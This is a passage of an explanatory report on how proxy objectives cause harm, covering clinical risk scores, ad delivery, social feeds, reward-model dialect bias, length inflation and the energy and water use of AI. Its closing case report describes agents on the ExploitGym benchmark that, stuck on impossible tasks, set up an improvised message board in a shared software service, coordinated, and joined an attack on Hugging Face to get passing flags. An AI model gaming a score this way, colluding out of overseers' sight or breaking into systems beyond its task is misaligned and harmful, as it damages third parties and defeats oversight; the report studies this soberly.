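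The target was at fault in the hospital case, but leaving race out of a model can also do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, also from 2024, describes a case in which records of family medical history were less complete for Black patients, and a model that ignored race underestimated their risk. When the researchers added race, Black people's share of the half of participants at highest predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent.

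Here the fault was in the data, and including race as an input to the model helped correct for it. Doing the same would do little for the hospital's program, because Black and White patients with the same score already had similar costs, so there was almost no error in predicted spending to correct.

### How the price of attention affects who sees an advert

Online advertising can produce unequal outcomes even if an advertiser asks to reach everybody. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advert, and the platform decides which of those people see it. The platform auctions each opportunity to show an advert, and some people cost more to reach because more advertisers want their attention.

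Suppose an employer has $300 and wants as many people as possible to see a job advert. Showing it to a man costs 1 cent and showing it to a woman costs 1.5 cents. A system that maximises views will spend everything on men and get 30,000 views. Showing the advert to equal numbers of men and women would give 12,000 views each, or 24,000 in total. That is a fifth fewer, and a system scored only on views gets no credit for the equal split. Real prices vary from person to person and change as the system buys more views, so the result is usually a skew rather than total exclusion.

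In *An Empirical Study of Apparent Gender-Based Discrimination in the Display of STEM Career Ads*, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker describe a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology. The advert was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Women who did see it were no less likely than men to click. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to the higher price of showing adverts to younger women, because other advertisers compete heavily for their attention.

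In this case the proxy, cost-effectiveness, leaves out something the advertiser wanted. A cosmetics company that bids for women's attention can push a job advert out of their feeds without knowing the job exists. The gap can therefore appear even if the platform has good data about women and correctly estimates their interest in science, and even if the other advertisers aren't prejudiced.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports experiments on Facebook in which an advert's budget and content each contributed significantly to skew in who saw it, even when the advertiser's targeting was highly inclusive. Budget can matter because an advertiser with little money mainly wins the cheapest auctions. Content can matter because Facebook predicts how relevant an advert will be to each user and favours the people it expects to respond.

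These experiments separate the platform's delivery from the advertiser's targeting, which matters for deciding who is responsible. They are less able to explain why the platform predicts that an advert will be more relevant to some people than others. If few women drive lorries, few may click on an advert for a driving job, so even an accurate prediction of clicks would lead the platform to show it to fewer women and continue an existing inequality. But the platform might also have too little data on women who would be interested, and an outsider who sees only the final audience can't easily tell which explanation applies.

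A more recent paper, *Into the Unknown* (2026), is about how to account for missing demographic data when trying to reduce skew in ad delivery. Even measuring the skew is difficult if a platform doesn't know every user's gender. Suppose an ad reaches 60 men, 40 women and 50 people of unknown gender. The audience is balanced at 75 each if 35 of the unknown viewers are women, but it has 95 men and 55 women if 35 of them are men. An auditor who drops the unknown viewers could therefore find a skew that doesn't exist or miss part of one that does.

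*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a legal settlement over ad delivery in which Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed with the US Department of Justice to monitor and adjust who sees adverts for housing, jobs and credit. The audits above measure only who sees an advert, so further evidence is needed to establish how many people miss out on a job or a home as a result.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

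Researchers can ask users of a social media feed whether they want what it shows them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

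Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. They reported what emotions each tweet expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about partisanship and hostility towards the other side. Every participant rated tweets from both feeds, so differences between people can't explain differences between the feeds. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

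The effects compare the engagement-based feed with the chronological one. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
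| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the engagement-based feed angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological tweets. The effects on what participants wanted were much smaller. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking increased time spent on the site.

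Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed. However, most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. What users say they want is therefore an imperfect proxy for what is good for society, and perhaps for the users themselves.

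This third feed had the advantage of using people's actual answers, most of which a real platform would have to predict. But it could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement-based ranking had already selected.

The audit is fairly strong evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people say they want in political content. It does not measure inequality, because its main results are averages over all participants and don't establish whether poorer users lost more than richer ones. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The results describe reactions to individual tweets at one time. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarisation after two weeks to three months.

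A later audit does compare groups, though political rather than economic ones. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition, caring or personal success. They then compared the posts that the algorithm promoted with the values that users said they held.

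The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between the values the algorithm promoted and users' own values was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of this difference. People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, the predicted chance of a reply could count up to 27 times as much as the predicted chance of a like. A user who replied angrily to a post could therefore be shown more posts like it.

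This would be an error of target, because the score counts an objection as a sign of interest. But Epstein and colleagues didn't test the explanation by changing the weights, and their data on personal engagement included only 961 labelled events from 149 people. Posts with high engagement across the platform also fit Republicans' values better, so the mix of people who use X may contribute to the gap.

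### Dialect and demographic bias in reward models

Reward models are harder to audit because their scores affect users only indirectly, through the chatbots that developers train on them. Researchers can still test whether a reward model gives different scores to texts that should score the same.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and versions of the same texts in White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences 4 per cent less often, on average, for the African American Language texts, and often gave them lower scores. Because the paired texts have the same content, the comparison is good evidence that dialect affects the score. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be too few African American Language texts in the training data, prejudice among the people who rated the answers, or something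 the models had learned earlier.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a statistically significant difference between dialects in eight reward models and no significant difference in two others. Which dialect a model favoured depended on the task, so the same reward model could favour standard English on one topic and African American English on another. In one case, further training of the underlying language model turned an average advantage of 0.41 points for standard English into a disadvantage of 0.19 points.

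*The Dialect Tax* found that reward models gave higher scores to words found only in the dialect than to words found only in standard English, so the bias does not seem to come from a penalty on dialect words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) studied ordinary language models and found that they preferred to continue African American English text in standard English, with grammatical features the strongest triggers. The two papers tested different kinds of model, but both suggest that a list of forbidden or protected words wouldn't solve the problem.

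Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and some of the reward model's bias comes from that earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) built reward models from different language models, using the same source and quantity of preference data. The reward models still favoured different values, and these differences matched those between the original language models.

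This design isolates the effect of the starting model. A company that recruits perfectly representative raters could therefore still end up with a biased reward model. The experiment doesn't show whether the original text was unrepresentative or accurately recorded attitudes common in society.

Other audits examine whose opinions a reward model reflects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics and could reward harmful stereotypes. Instructing a reward model to adopt a group's perspective was not enough to fix this. A single model that pools everyone's preferences would be expected to match some groups poorly, but the mismatch could also come from the choice of raters or the starting model, and comparing opinions can't separate these causes.

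A single bias score can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models prefer text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but prefer text that fits stereotypes about gender and occupation. When researchers average the results, these preferences cancel out and the model looks neutral. Results also vary between tests. Of five models that the paper examined closely, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

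### When a biased score changes what a model does

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model by changing only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and keeping the answer the same. The reward model systematically scored the answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man, though a difference in scores doesn't always change behaviour.

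Even so, training may not favour white people and men. In a common training method called GRPO, a chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how they score relative to one another. Suppose three answers score 4, 5 and 6, and a change in the prompt raises each score by 1. The best answer is still one point above the average, so the chatbot learns the same thing from both prompts.

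The same reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the person in the prompt. This does affect training, because it changes the relative scores of the answers. A chatbot can then raise its reward by giving people of different races or genders different answers to the same question.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) studied reward models that score the quality of images. The scores depended on the race and gender of the person depicted, and optimising an image generator for these scores measurably changed who appeared in its images. The pattern of scores resembled real demographic distributions, which suggests that the models had learned what is common and treated it as a sign of quality.

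This audit is closer than the others to the experiments in the previous section, because the researchers could observe both the proxy and the effect of optimising it. It shows that the bias can pass from the score to the output. It does not show whether the people who appear less often suffer a material loss.

### Do predictors and rankers behave like optimisers?

The theory and experiments in earlier sections apply only partly to the systems in these audits, because most of them are not agents that learn by trial and error. The hospital's program only predicts a number. It can't take actions that raise a patient's spending, and it doesn't search for unexpected ways to achieve a high score. The proof that an optimiser will drive unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds therefore doesn't apply to it.

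Greater capability would also have a limited effect. As the program improved, its predictions would approach actual spending, and the remaining errors in selecting patients would come from the difference between spending and need. Improvement wouldn't remove that difference or make it grow without limit. Wide use is the more obvious danger, because if every hospital buys a program with the same target, a patient whom one hospital overlooks can't expect another to notice her.

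Ad delivery fits the theory better because the system chooses who sees each advert, observes the result and adjusts, all within a fixed budget. In the $300 example, a system that couldn't predict prices might show the advert to men and women about equally, while one that predicted them well would find the cheaper audience and show the advert almost entirely to men. This is still a prediction, because none of the audits compares weak and strong delivery systems on the same advert.

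Feeds fall in between. A feed may only rank posts by predicted engagement, but users respond to what it shows them, and it learns from their responses. If angry posts reach more readers, people have a reason to write more of them, and the chronological feed then contains more angry posts too. An audit that compares the ranked and chronological feeds on a single day would miss this part of the harm because it would appear in both.

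## Measurements of energy, water and computing use

A system's electricity use is much easier to measure than a patient's health or a reader's satisfaction. Estimating how much of that use a better objective would have avoided is harder. A chatbot may write a long answer because its reward model scores longer answers higher or because the user asked a hard question, and the electricity measurement alone does not show which.

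A bad proxy could increase resource use in at least four ways. The evidence is strongest for the first, which is that training can reward long answers. Benchmarks can also reward accuracy regardless of the resources used. Data centre managers can improve an efficiency ratio while total consumption grows. Software that sends work wherever it is cheapest can concentrate pollution and water use in a few places.

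### The energy cost of a longer answer

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy that graphics processors (GPUs) use to run language models. On Nvidia's B200 processors, the average conversational answer had 717 tokens (words or parts of words) and used 184 joules. The average answer to a reasoning problem was about ten times as long, at 6,988 tokens, but used 25 times as much energy, at 4,625 joules.

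The energy used per answer rises faster than the answer's length because longer answers take up more memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token in an unfinished answer, so fewer long answers fit in the processor's memory at once, and each token takes a larger share of the processor's power. Chung and colleagues measured this in Qwen 3 32B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning first. In conversation, the processor handled up to 512 answers at a time and used 0.151 joules per token. In problem solving, it handled at most 128 and used 0.312 joules per token. The problem-solving answers also had eleven times as many tokens, so the energy per answer rose from 95 to 2,192 joules.

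That comparison uses one model but two sets of questions. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran 86 open-weight models on seven benchmarks. In 44 cases, they could compare the same model on the same questions and hardware with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average, so much of the 23-fold gap for Qwen 3 32B probably reflects harder questions.

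Reasoning usually raised accuracy as well as energy use. The median gain was 4.5 points, but eight of the 44 models scored lower with reasoning on. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. Some models scored lower because they reached the limit on answer length before they finished. When Yang and Armour raised the limit for four models, scores on a mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy.

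Neither study includes cooling or the rest of the data centre. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimate the full amount for a single query. Their formula for the energy in watt-hours is, in essence,

E = k × P × L ÷ (3.6 × T),

where P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of tokens in the answer, T is how many tokens the server writes per second across all its users, and k is a multiplier for cooling and other overheads. For example, a server that draws 7.14 kilowatts and writes 2,300 tokens a second, with overheads of 20 per cent, uses about 0.31 watt-hours on a 300-token answer.

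For models with over 200 billion parameters, Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that the median energy use is 0.31 watt-hours for ordinary queries and 3.91 watt-hours for long ones (median 5,000 tokens). The lower figure is close to those disclosed by Google (0.24) and OpenAI (0.34) for their own chatbots. A widely cited 2023 estimate of 2.9 watt-hours assumed that the server handled one query at a time, which wastes most of its capacity.

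The figure for long queries is probably too low, because Oviedo and colleagues assume that a server's speed stops falling once an answer passes 4,000 tokens. Yang and Armour tested answers of up to 128,000 tokens and found that the last tokens took between 2.0 and 4.9 times as much energy as the first.

A small share of queries with long answers can account for most of the energy used. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of the queries had long answers, the total would be 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and that tenth would account for more than half of it.

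### Rewards that make answers longer than necessary

Measuring how much of a chatbot's answer is padding requires comparing it with a shorter answer that is at least as good.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) come close to doing this in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained copies of the same models with GRPO, the method that compares answers to the same prompt. Some copies learned from the ordinary reward and others from a reward that shrinks as the answer gets longer. The table gives the score on each test, followed by the average number of tokens. In the first four rows, the reward came from a reward model. In the last two, it came from checking whether the answer was correct.

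| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval (chat) | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
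| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 (hard maths) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH500 (easier maths) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |

With the ordinary reward, the chat models' answers at least doubled in length. The length-adjusted models scored slightly better with far fewer tokens, so the extra text seems to have added nothing the tests could detect. One model's longer answers scored worse than its answers had before training.

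Training on correctness made answers to the hard problems shorter and more accurate, but it made answers to the easier ones a quarter longer without improving the score.

These are small models, and Li and colleagues were testing their own method. The chat scores also come from language models, which may share some of the reward model's biases. But a bias toward long answers would have favoured the ordinary reward, so it can't explain why the shorter answers did better.

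A reward for correctness can lengthen answers even though it isn't based on length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces part of this effect to how GRPO spreads a reward across an answer. If a wrong answer earns a penalty of 1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The same arithmetic encourages short correct answers, but models that learned from both kinds of answer still wrote more than models that learned only from correct ones. This part of the waste is an unintended effect of the training formula, which developers could correct while still rewarding correctness.

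### What happens to accuracy when developers penalise length

The simplest correction is to subtract points for every token, but this can teach a model to give up on questions that need long answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty is 0.6 times the answer's length divided by the average length. A correct answer of twice the average length then scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the −0.06 for a wrong answer a tenth of the average length.

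Li and colleagues divide the reward by 1 + 0.33 × (length ÷ average length) instead of subtracting a penalty from it. The long correct answer now earns 0.60, and a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is.

A fixed token limit can reduce accuracy on hard questions, which need more reasoning than easy ones. When Li and colleagues imposed a limit of 4,000 tokens during training, accuracy on MATH500 barely changed, from 87.2 to 86.5 per cent, and answers became about 75 per cent shorter. On the harder AIME, accuracy fell from 41.0 to 32.5 per cent. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model that makes decisions. Training with a budget of 2,048 tokens improved accuracy by 2.5 points on problems that had needed little reasoning beforehand and reduced it by 5.9 points on problems that had needed a lot.

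More selective length penalties do less damage to accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalising every reasoning step equally severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Penalising steps selectively matched the average accuracy of the best evenly spread penalty, with answers averaging 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

So some of the length is wasteful and some is useful, and a crude penalty removes both. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A reward model that ignored length completely might therefore be a worse proxy for what people want.

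In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the content of 500 answers to mostly factual questions and found that the core answer made up about 42 per cent of the text. About 18 per cent was irrelevant and 5 per cent was pleasantries. Most of the rest was explanation or further information that some readers might value. Asking for only the minimal answer shortened the text by up to 88 per cent and reduced energy use by up to 58 per cent.

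Poddar and colleagues also report that this sometimes improved the quality of the answers. However, they measured quality by overlap with short reference answers, which favored brief answers. Several of the models were small and old, and some kept writing almost up to the 2,000-token limit, so the savings would probably be smaller with a current chatbot.

Tokens are themselves only a proxy for energy. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generate puts 18 to 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order for energy. Two of Google's Gemma models wrote almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. A developer who penalises tokens can make one model more economical, but a buyer who compares models by token counts may choose the wrong one. (A firm that ranks its employees by how many tokens they use has the opposite problem, because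 it rewards consumption directly.)

### Competition on accuracy alone

Leaderboards typically report accuracy without energy use. The view that researchers should judge models by their efficiency as well as their accuracy takes its name from *Green AI*, a 2020 article by Roy Schwartz and three colleagues. Later researchers mostly argued about how to measure efficiency. Yang and Armour cite several who point out that counts of parameters, arithmetic operations or tokens don't determine how much energy a model uses. Yang and Armour want benchmarks to report measured energy and test conditions next to each score.

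Their own results suggest that configurations with similar scores can differ widely in energy use. They compared 82 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as reasoning on or off. For 61 of them, an alternative on the same hardware scored at least as well and used less energy. Those 61 used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the alternative. In the worst case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49.

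On each of the three types of hardware, a model with reasoning on scored highest, but a model with reasoning off came within five points of it while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. Whether the higher score is worth the extra energy depends on the task. A few points may matter a great deal in medicine but very little in an email summary.

Rankings based only on accuracy also fail to reward developers for saving energy with little loss of accuracy. In Yang and Armour's tests, storing a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced energy use by about a quarter and lowered the median score by only 0.15 points. A leaderboard without energy figures would show only the slightly lower score.

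An energy figure can also mislead if the test doesn't resemble normal use. Yang and Armour kept their processors fully loaded. At a lighter load, with a processor handling only 8 to 16 requests at a time, Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models used a median of 30 per cent more energy than 16-bit ones. The choice of hardware matters less for rankings. In Yang and Armour's tests, it changed the absolute figures by a factor of up to about four but left the models in almost the same order.

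None of this shows that benchmarks cause the waste. Developers may build expensive models because customers will pay for slightly higher scores, in which case they would keep doing so even if leaderboards reported energy use. An inefficient model also wastes very little if nobody runs it.

Even without a leaderboard, developers have some reason to economise, mainly because processors are expensive. Yang and Armour compared several ways to match the speed of one high-end workstation card. Buying the hardware cost between $24,000 and $34,000, while running it cost between $500 and $1,700 a year in electricity. Operators therefore want each processor to do more work, which usually saves energy too. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes a model that needs an eighth as much long-term storage for intermediate results as its predecessor. But faster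 hardware can use more energy. One desktop machine in Yang and Armour's tests used little more than half the workstation card's energy but took much longer, so buyers who need speed wouldn't choose it.

### Efficiency ratios for data centres

Data centres also use energy for cooling and power conversion. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy of the facility ÷ energy of the computing equipment.

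A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Oviedo and colleagues assume that most large AI data centres have a PUE between 1.05 and 1.40, in line with operators' public reports.

A facility's PUE can improve while its energy consumption grows. Suppose a facility uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for overhead, so its PUE is 1.20. If it expands to 200 units for computing and 30 for overhead, its PUE improves to 1.15, but its total energy use rises from 120 to 230 units. Overhead, which the ratio is meant to control, also grows by half.

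Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used for computing, can worsen even when the data centre saves energy. If better software halves computing energy from 100 units to 50, overhead may fall only from 20 to 15, because some of it doesn't depend on how busy the machines are. Total energy use falls from 120 to 65, but PUE worsens from 1.20 to 1.30. A manager whose bonus depended on PUE would therefore have a reason to prefer chatbots that write unnecessarily long answers, which take more computing energy.

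PUE is still useful for its intended purpose, comparing the overheads of facilities that do similar work, but it covers a fairly small part of the problem. For the same computing, a facility with a PUE of 1.40 uses a third more energy than one with a PUE of 1.05. By comparison, Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a long answer uses thirteen times as much energy as an ordinary one.

Using less energy for cooling can increase water use. A data center can cool its machines by evaporating water, which takes relatively little electricity, or with chillers, which use less water but more electricity. Generating electricity often consumes water too, so chillers move part of the water use to power stations.

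A hypothetical facility uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity for computing, supplied by power stations that consume 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. It needs another 10 megawatt-hours for overhead and 150,000 litres of water on site if it uses evaporative cooling, or 30 megawatt-hours for overhead and no water on site if it uses chillers.

| Cooling | PUE | Water on site (litres) | Water at power stations (litres) | Total water (litres) |
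|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 1.10 | 150,000 | 220,000 | 370,000 |
| Chillers | 1.30 | 0 | 260,000 | 260,000 |

The facility with the better PUE uses more water. With these numbers, chillers would save water overall unless the power stations consumed more than 7.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The better choice also depends on where the water comes from, since using 150,000 litres matters more in a desert than beside a large river.

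Figures per query have some of the same weaknesses as PUE. Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.26 millilitres of water and produced emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. It also reported that emissions per prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year, but total emissions could still have risen if people sent many more prompts.

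A median also gives little information about the longest answers. In the example from Oviedo and colleagues, making a tenth of the queries long more than doubles total energy use but hardly changes the energy used by the median query. The emissions figure depends partly on Google's contracts for clean electricity, and the electricity it contracts for may not match what power stations supply to its data centres from hour to hour.

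### Where the burden falls

A company with several data centres can use geographical load balancing software to send each request wherever processing it costs the least money, emits the least carbon or uses the least water. If the software's objective counts only the total across all regions, it can put most of the burden on one region.

Suppose the cooling for a day's requests would take 100,000 litres of water in region A or 110,000 in region B. Software that minimises total water use sends everything to A. If it instead divided the requests so that each region supplied the same amount of water, each would supply about 52,400 litres. Total use would rise by 4.8 per cent, but region A's water use would fall by almost half.

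*Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing* (2023), by Shaolei Ren and co-authors, proposes software that accounts for the region with the heaviest environmental burden. This resembles the max-min rule that Chakraborty and colleagues apply to groups of users. In a simulation of ten data centres running a large language model, the method significantly reduced regional differences in carbon and water footprints compared with existing methods.

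This is a good test of how the objective affects the distribution, because the requests and data centres stay the same and only the rule for placing the work changes. It is a simulation, though, so it doesn't establish how unequally real companies distribute their work.

The method also measures footprints, not harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power station emits it, so equalising carbon between regions does little for fairness unless carbon is a proxy for local air pollution. Using a litre of water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. Ren and his co-authors leave the effects on each region's ecology to future research. Equal burdens between regions also needn't mean equal burdens between rich and poor people, since a region can contain both.

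Ren has also worked with co-authors on the health costs of data centres' air pollution. Estimating these costs requires tracing the electricity to particular power stations and generators, calculating their emissions, modelling where the wind carries them, predicting how much extra illness and death they cause, and putting a price on that harm. Errors can accumulate across these steps, and the first is especially uncertain because a grid mixes power from many sources. The total may depend heavily on whether one counts the emissions of a grid's average power station or those of the one that runs because of the extra demand.

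On-site generation makes the source easier to identify. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that American developers are planning their own gas-fired plants because grid connections take so long. About a fifth of the projects it tracks by satellite have begun land clearing or construction. A developer that minimises the time to opening has a reason to accept pollution that affects people living nearby.

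Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* cites estimates that AI is likely to increase water use in many parts of the world, including some where water is already scarce. It warns that this could make life harder for people already disproportionately affected by climate change, but it doesn't measure the harm to them.

Data centres can also raise or lower what households pay for electricity. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 20 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours pays $250 a year towards it. If new data centres use another 5 TWh and the grid has enough spare capacity, the same cost is spread over more electricity, and the household pays $200. If the data centres require new lines and power stations that cost $500 million a year, and everyone pays the same rate, the household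 pays $300. If the data centres pay that $500 million themselves, the household pays $200.

The IEA gives the same explanation in general terms. Prices can rise where supply is tight and fall where there is a surplus, and policymakers decide who pays for new equipment. It adds that data centres are large, grow quickly and often request bigger connections than they need at first, which makes costly mismatches more likely. This explanation covers the conditions under which bills rise but does not measure how much they have risen. When bills rise, poorer households tend to lose a larger share of their income. The placement software has no incentive to avoid that outcome unless its operator faces the cost.

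### How much of the total comes from bad proxies?

Data centres used around 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, according to the IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA puts the total for 2025 at 485 TWh, a rise of 17 per cent. Global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent that year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent.

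These totals include email, banking, video streaming and everything else that runs in a data centre, so they don't measure the resources used because of misspecified objectives. Most of the electricity for AI may also serve goals that its operators and users have. If someone wants help with a difficult proof and gets it, the energy served that person's goal. The power station may still harm people living nearby, but that would be an externality of a system doing what its users asked.

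Padding in ordinary text answers can explain only a small part of data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Even if padding accounted for half of that, it would be about 0.4 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2025. By Oviedo and colleagues' estimates, a service with a billion queries a day, a tenth of them long, would use about 0.6 TWh a year.

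If bad proxies account for a large share of AI's resource use, the waste is more likely to be in long reasoning, video and agents that work for hours. The IEA reports that such tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. It is also hardest to determine how much computation these tasks needed.

To isolate the share due to a proxy, one would have to change the objective and keep everything else the same, including the starting model, the training data, the hardware and the requests. The share is then

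(energy with the proxy − energy with the better objective) ÷ energy with the proxy,

provided that the two systems serve people equally well. Using the number of tokens as a rough substitute for energy, the larger chat model of Li and colleagues gives (2,343 − 1,178) ÷ 2,343, or about half. That is an estimate for one small model and one reward model on one test, so it can't be applied to the 485 TWh.

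Measuring the energy wasted by a misspecified objective requires comparing the trained system with one that performs equally well, not with the same system before training. Suppose training on correctness doubles a model's energy use but also lets it solve many more problems. Comparing energy use before and after training would count all the extra energy as waste, though much of it may have gone into solutions that people wanted.

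A company could get a better estimate by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot, one trained with the ordinary reward and one with a corrected reward. It would need to measure energy per user, not per answer, because people who get an answer that is too short may ask more questions. It would also need to check whether users got what they needed, preferably with something other than the ratings that trained the chatbot, and to measure any rebound effect separately.

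Placement software is easier to test, because a company can replay the same requests under different rules, as Ren and his co-authors did in simulation. For PUE, researchers could compare managers whose targets cover total energy and water with managers whose targets cover only the ratio, though the facilities would have to be growing at similar rates. The influence of benchmarks is the hardest to isolate, because the whole industry competes on the same leaderboards. If only some leaderboards began to report energy, researchers could check whether developers' entries to those became more efficient, but many developers would submit the same model to both kinds.

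## Case reports: agents chasing a score, workers chasing token counts

Real failures seldom include a controlled comparison of two objectives, but two cases from 2026 left a record of what the people or programs involved were trying to do. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to get a passing score. In the spring, Meta employees competed to use the most AI, and some reportedly left agents running to climb the ranking. Both cases happened outside the laboratory, but they don't show how common such failures are.

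### What the agents had to do

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task specifies one flaw, and the instructions warn that any other route will fail. To pass, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof that it got in, so the flag is a proxy for skill. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products and gave some agents far more room to reason than customers get.

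Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model.

On an impossible task, no action satisfies both the proxy and the true objective. The most useful thing an agent can do is report that the task can't be done, but it can get a flag only by cheating.

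### From a stuck agent to an attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning, and they describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. One agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes for the others in a shared service for installing software. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

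That is 58 per cent of the agents on the board, but at most about 3.5 per cent of all those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The agents on the board weren't a random sample, since by OpenAI's count 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

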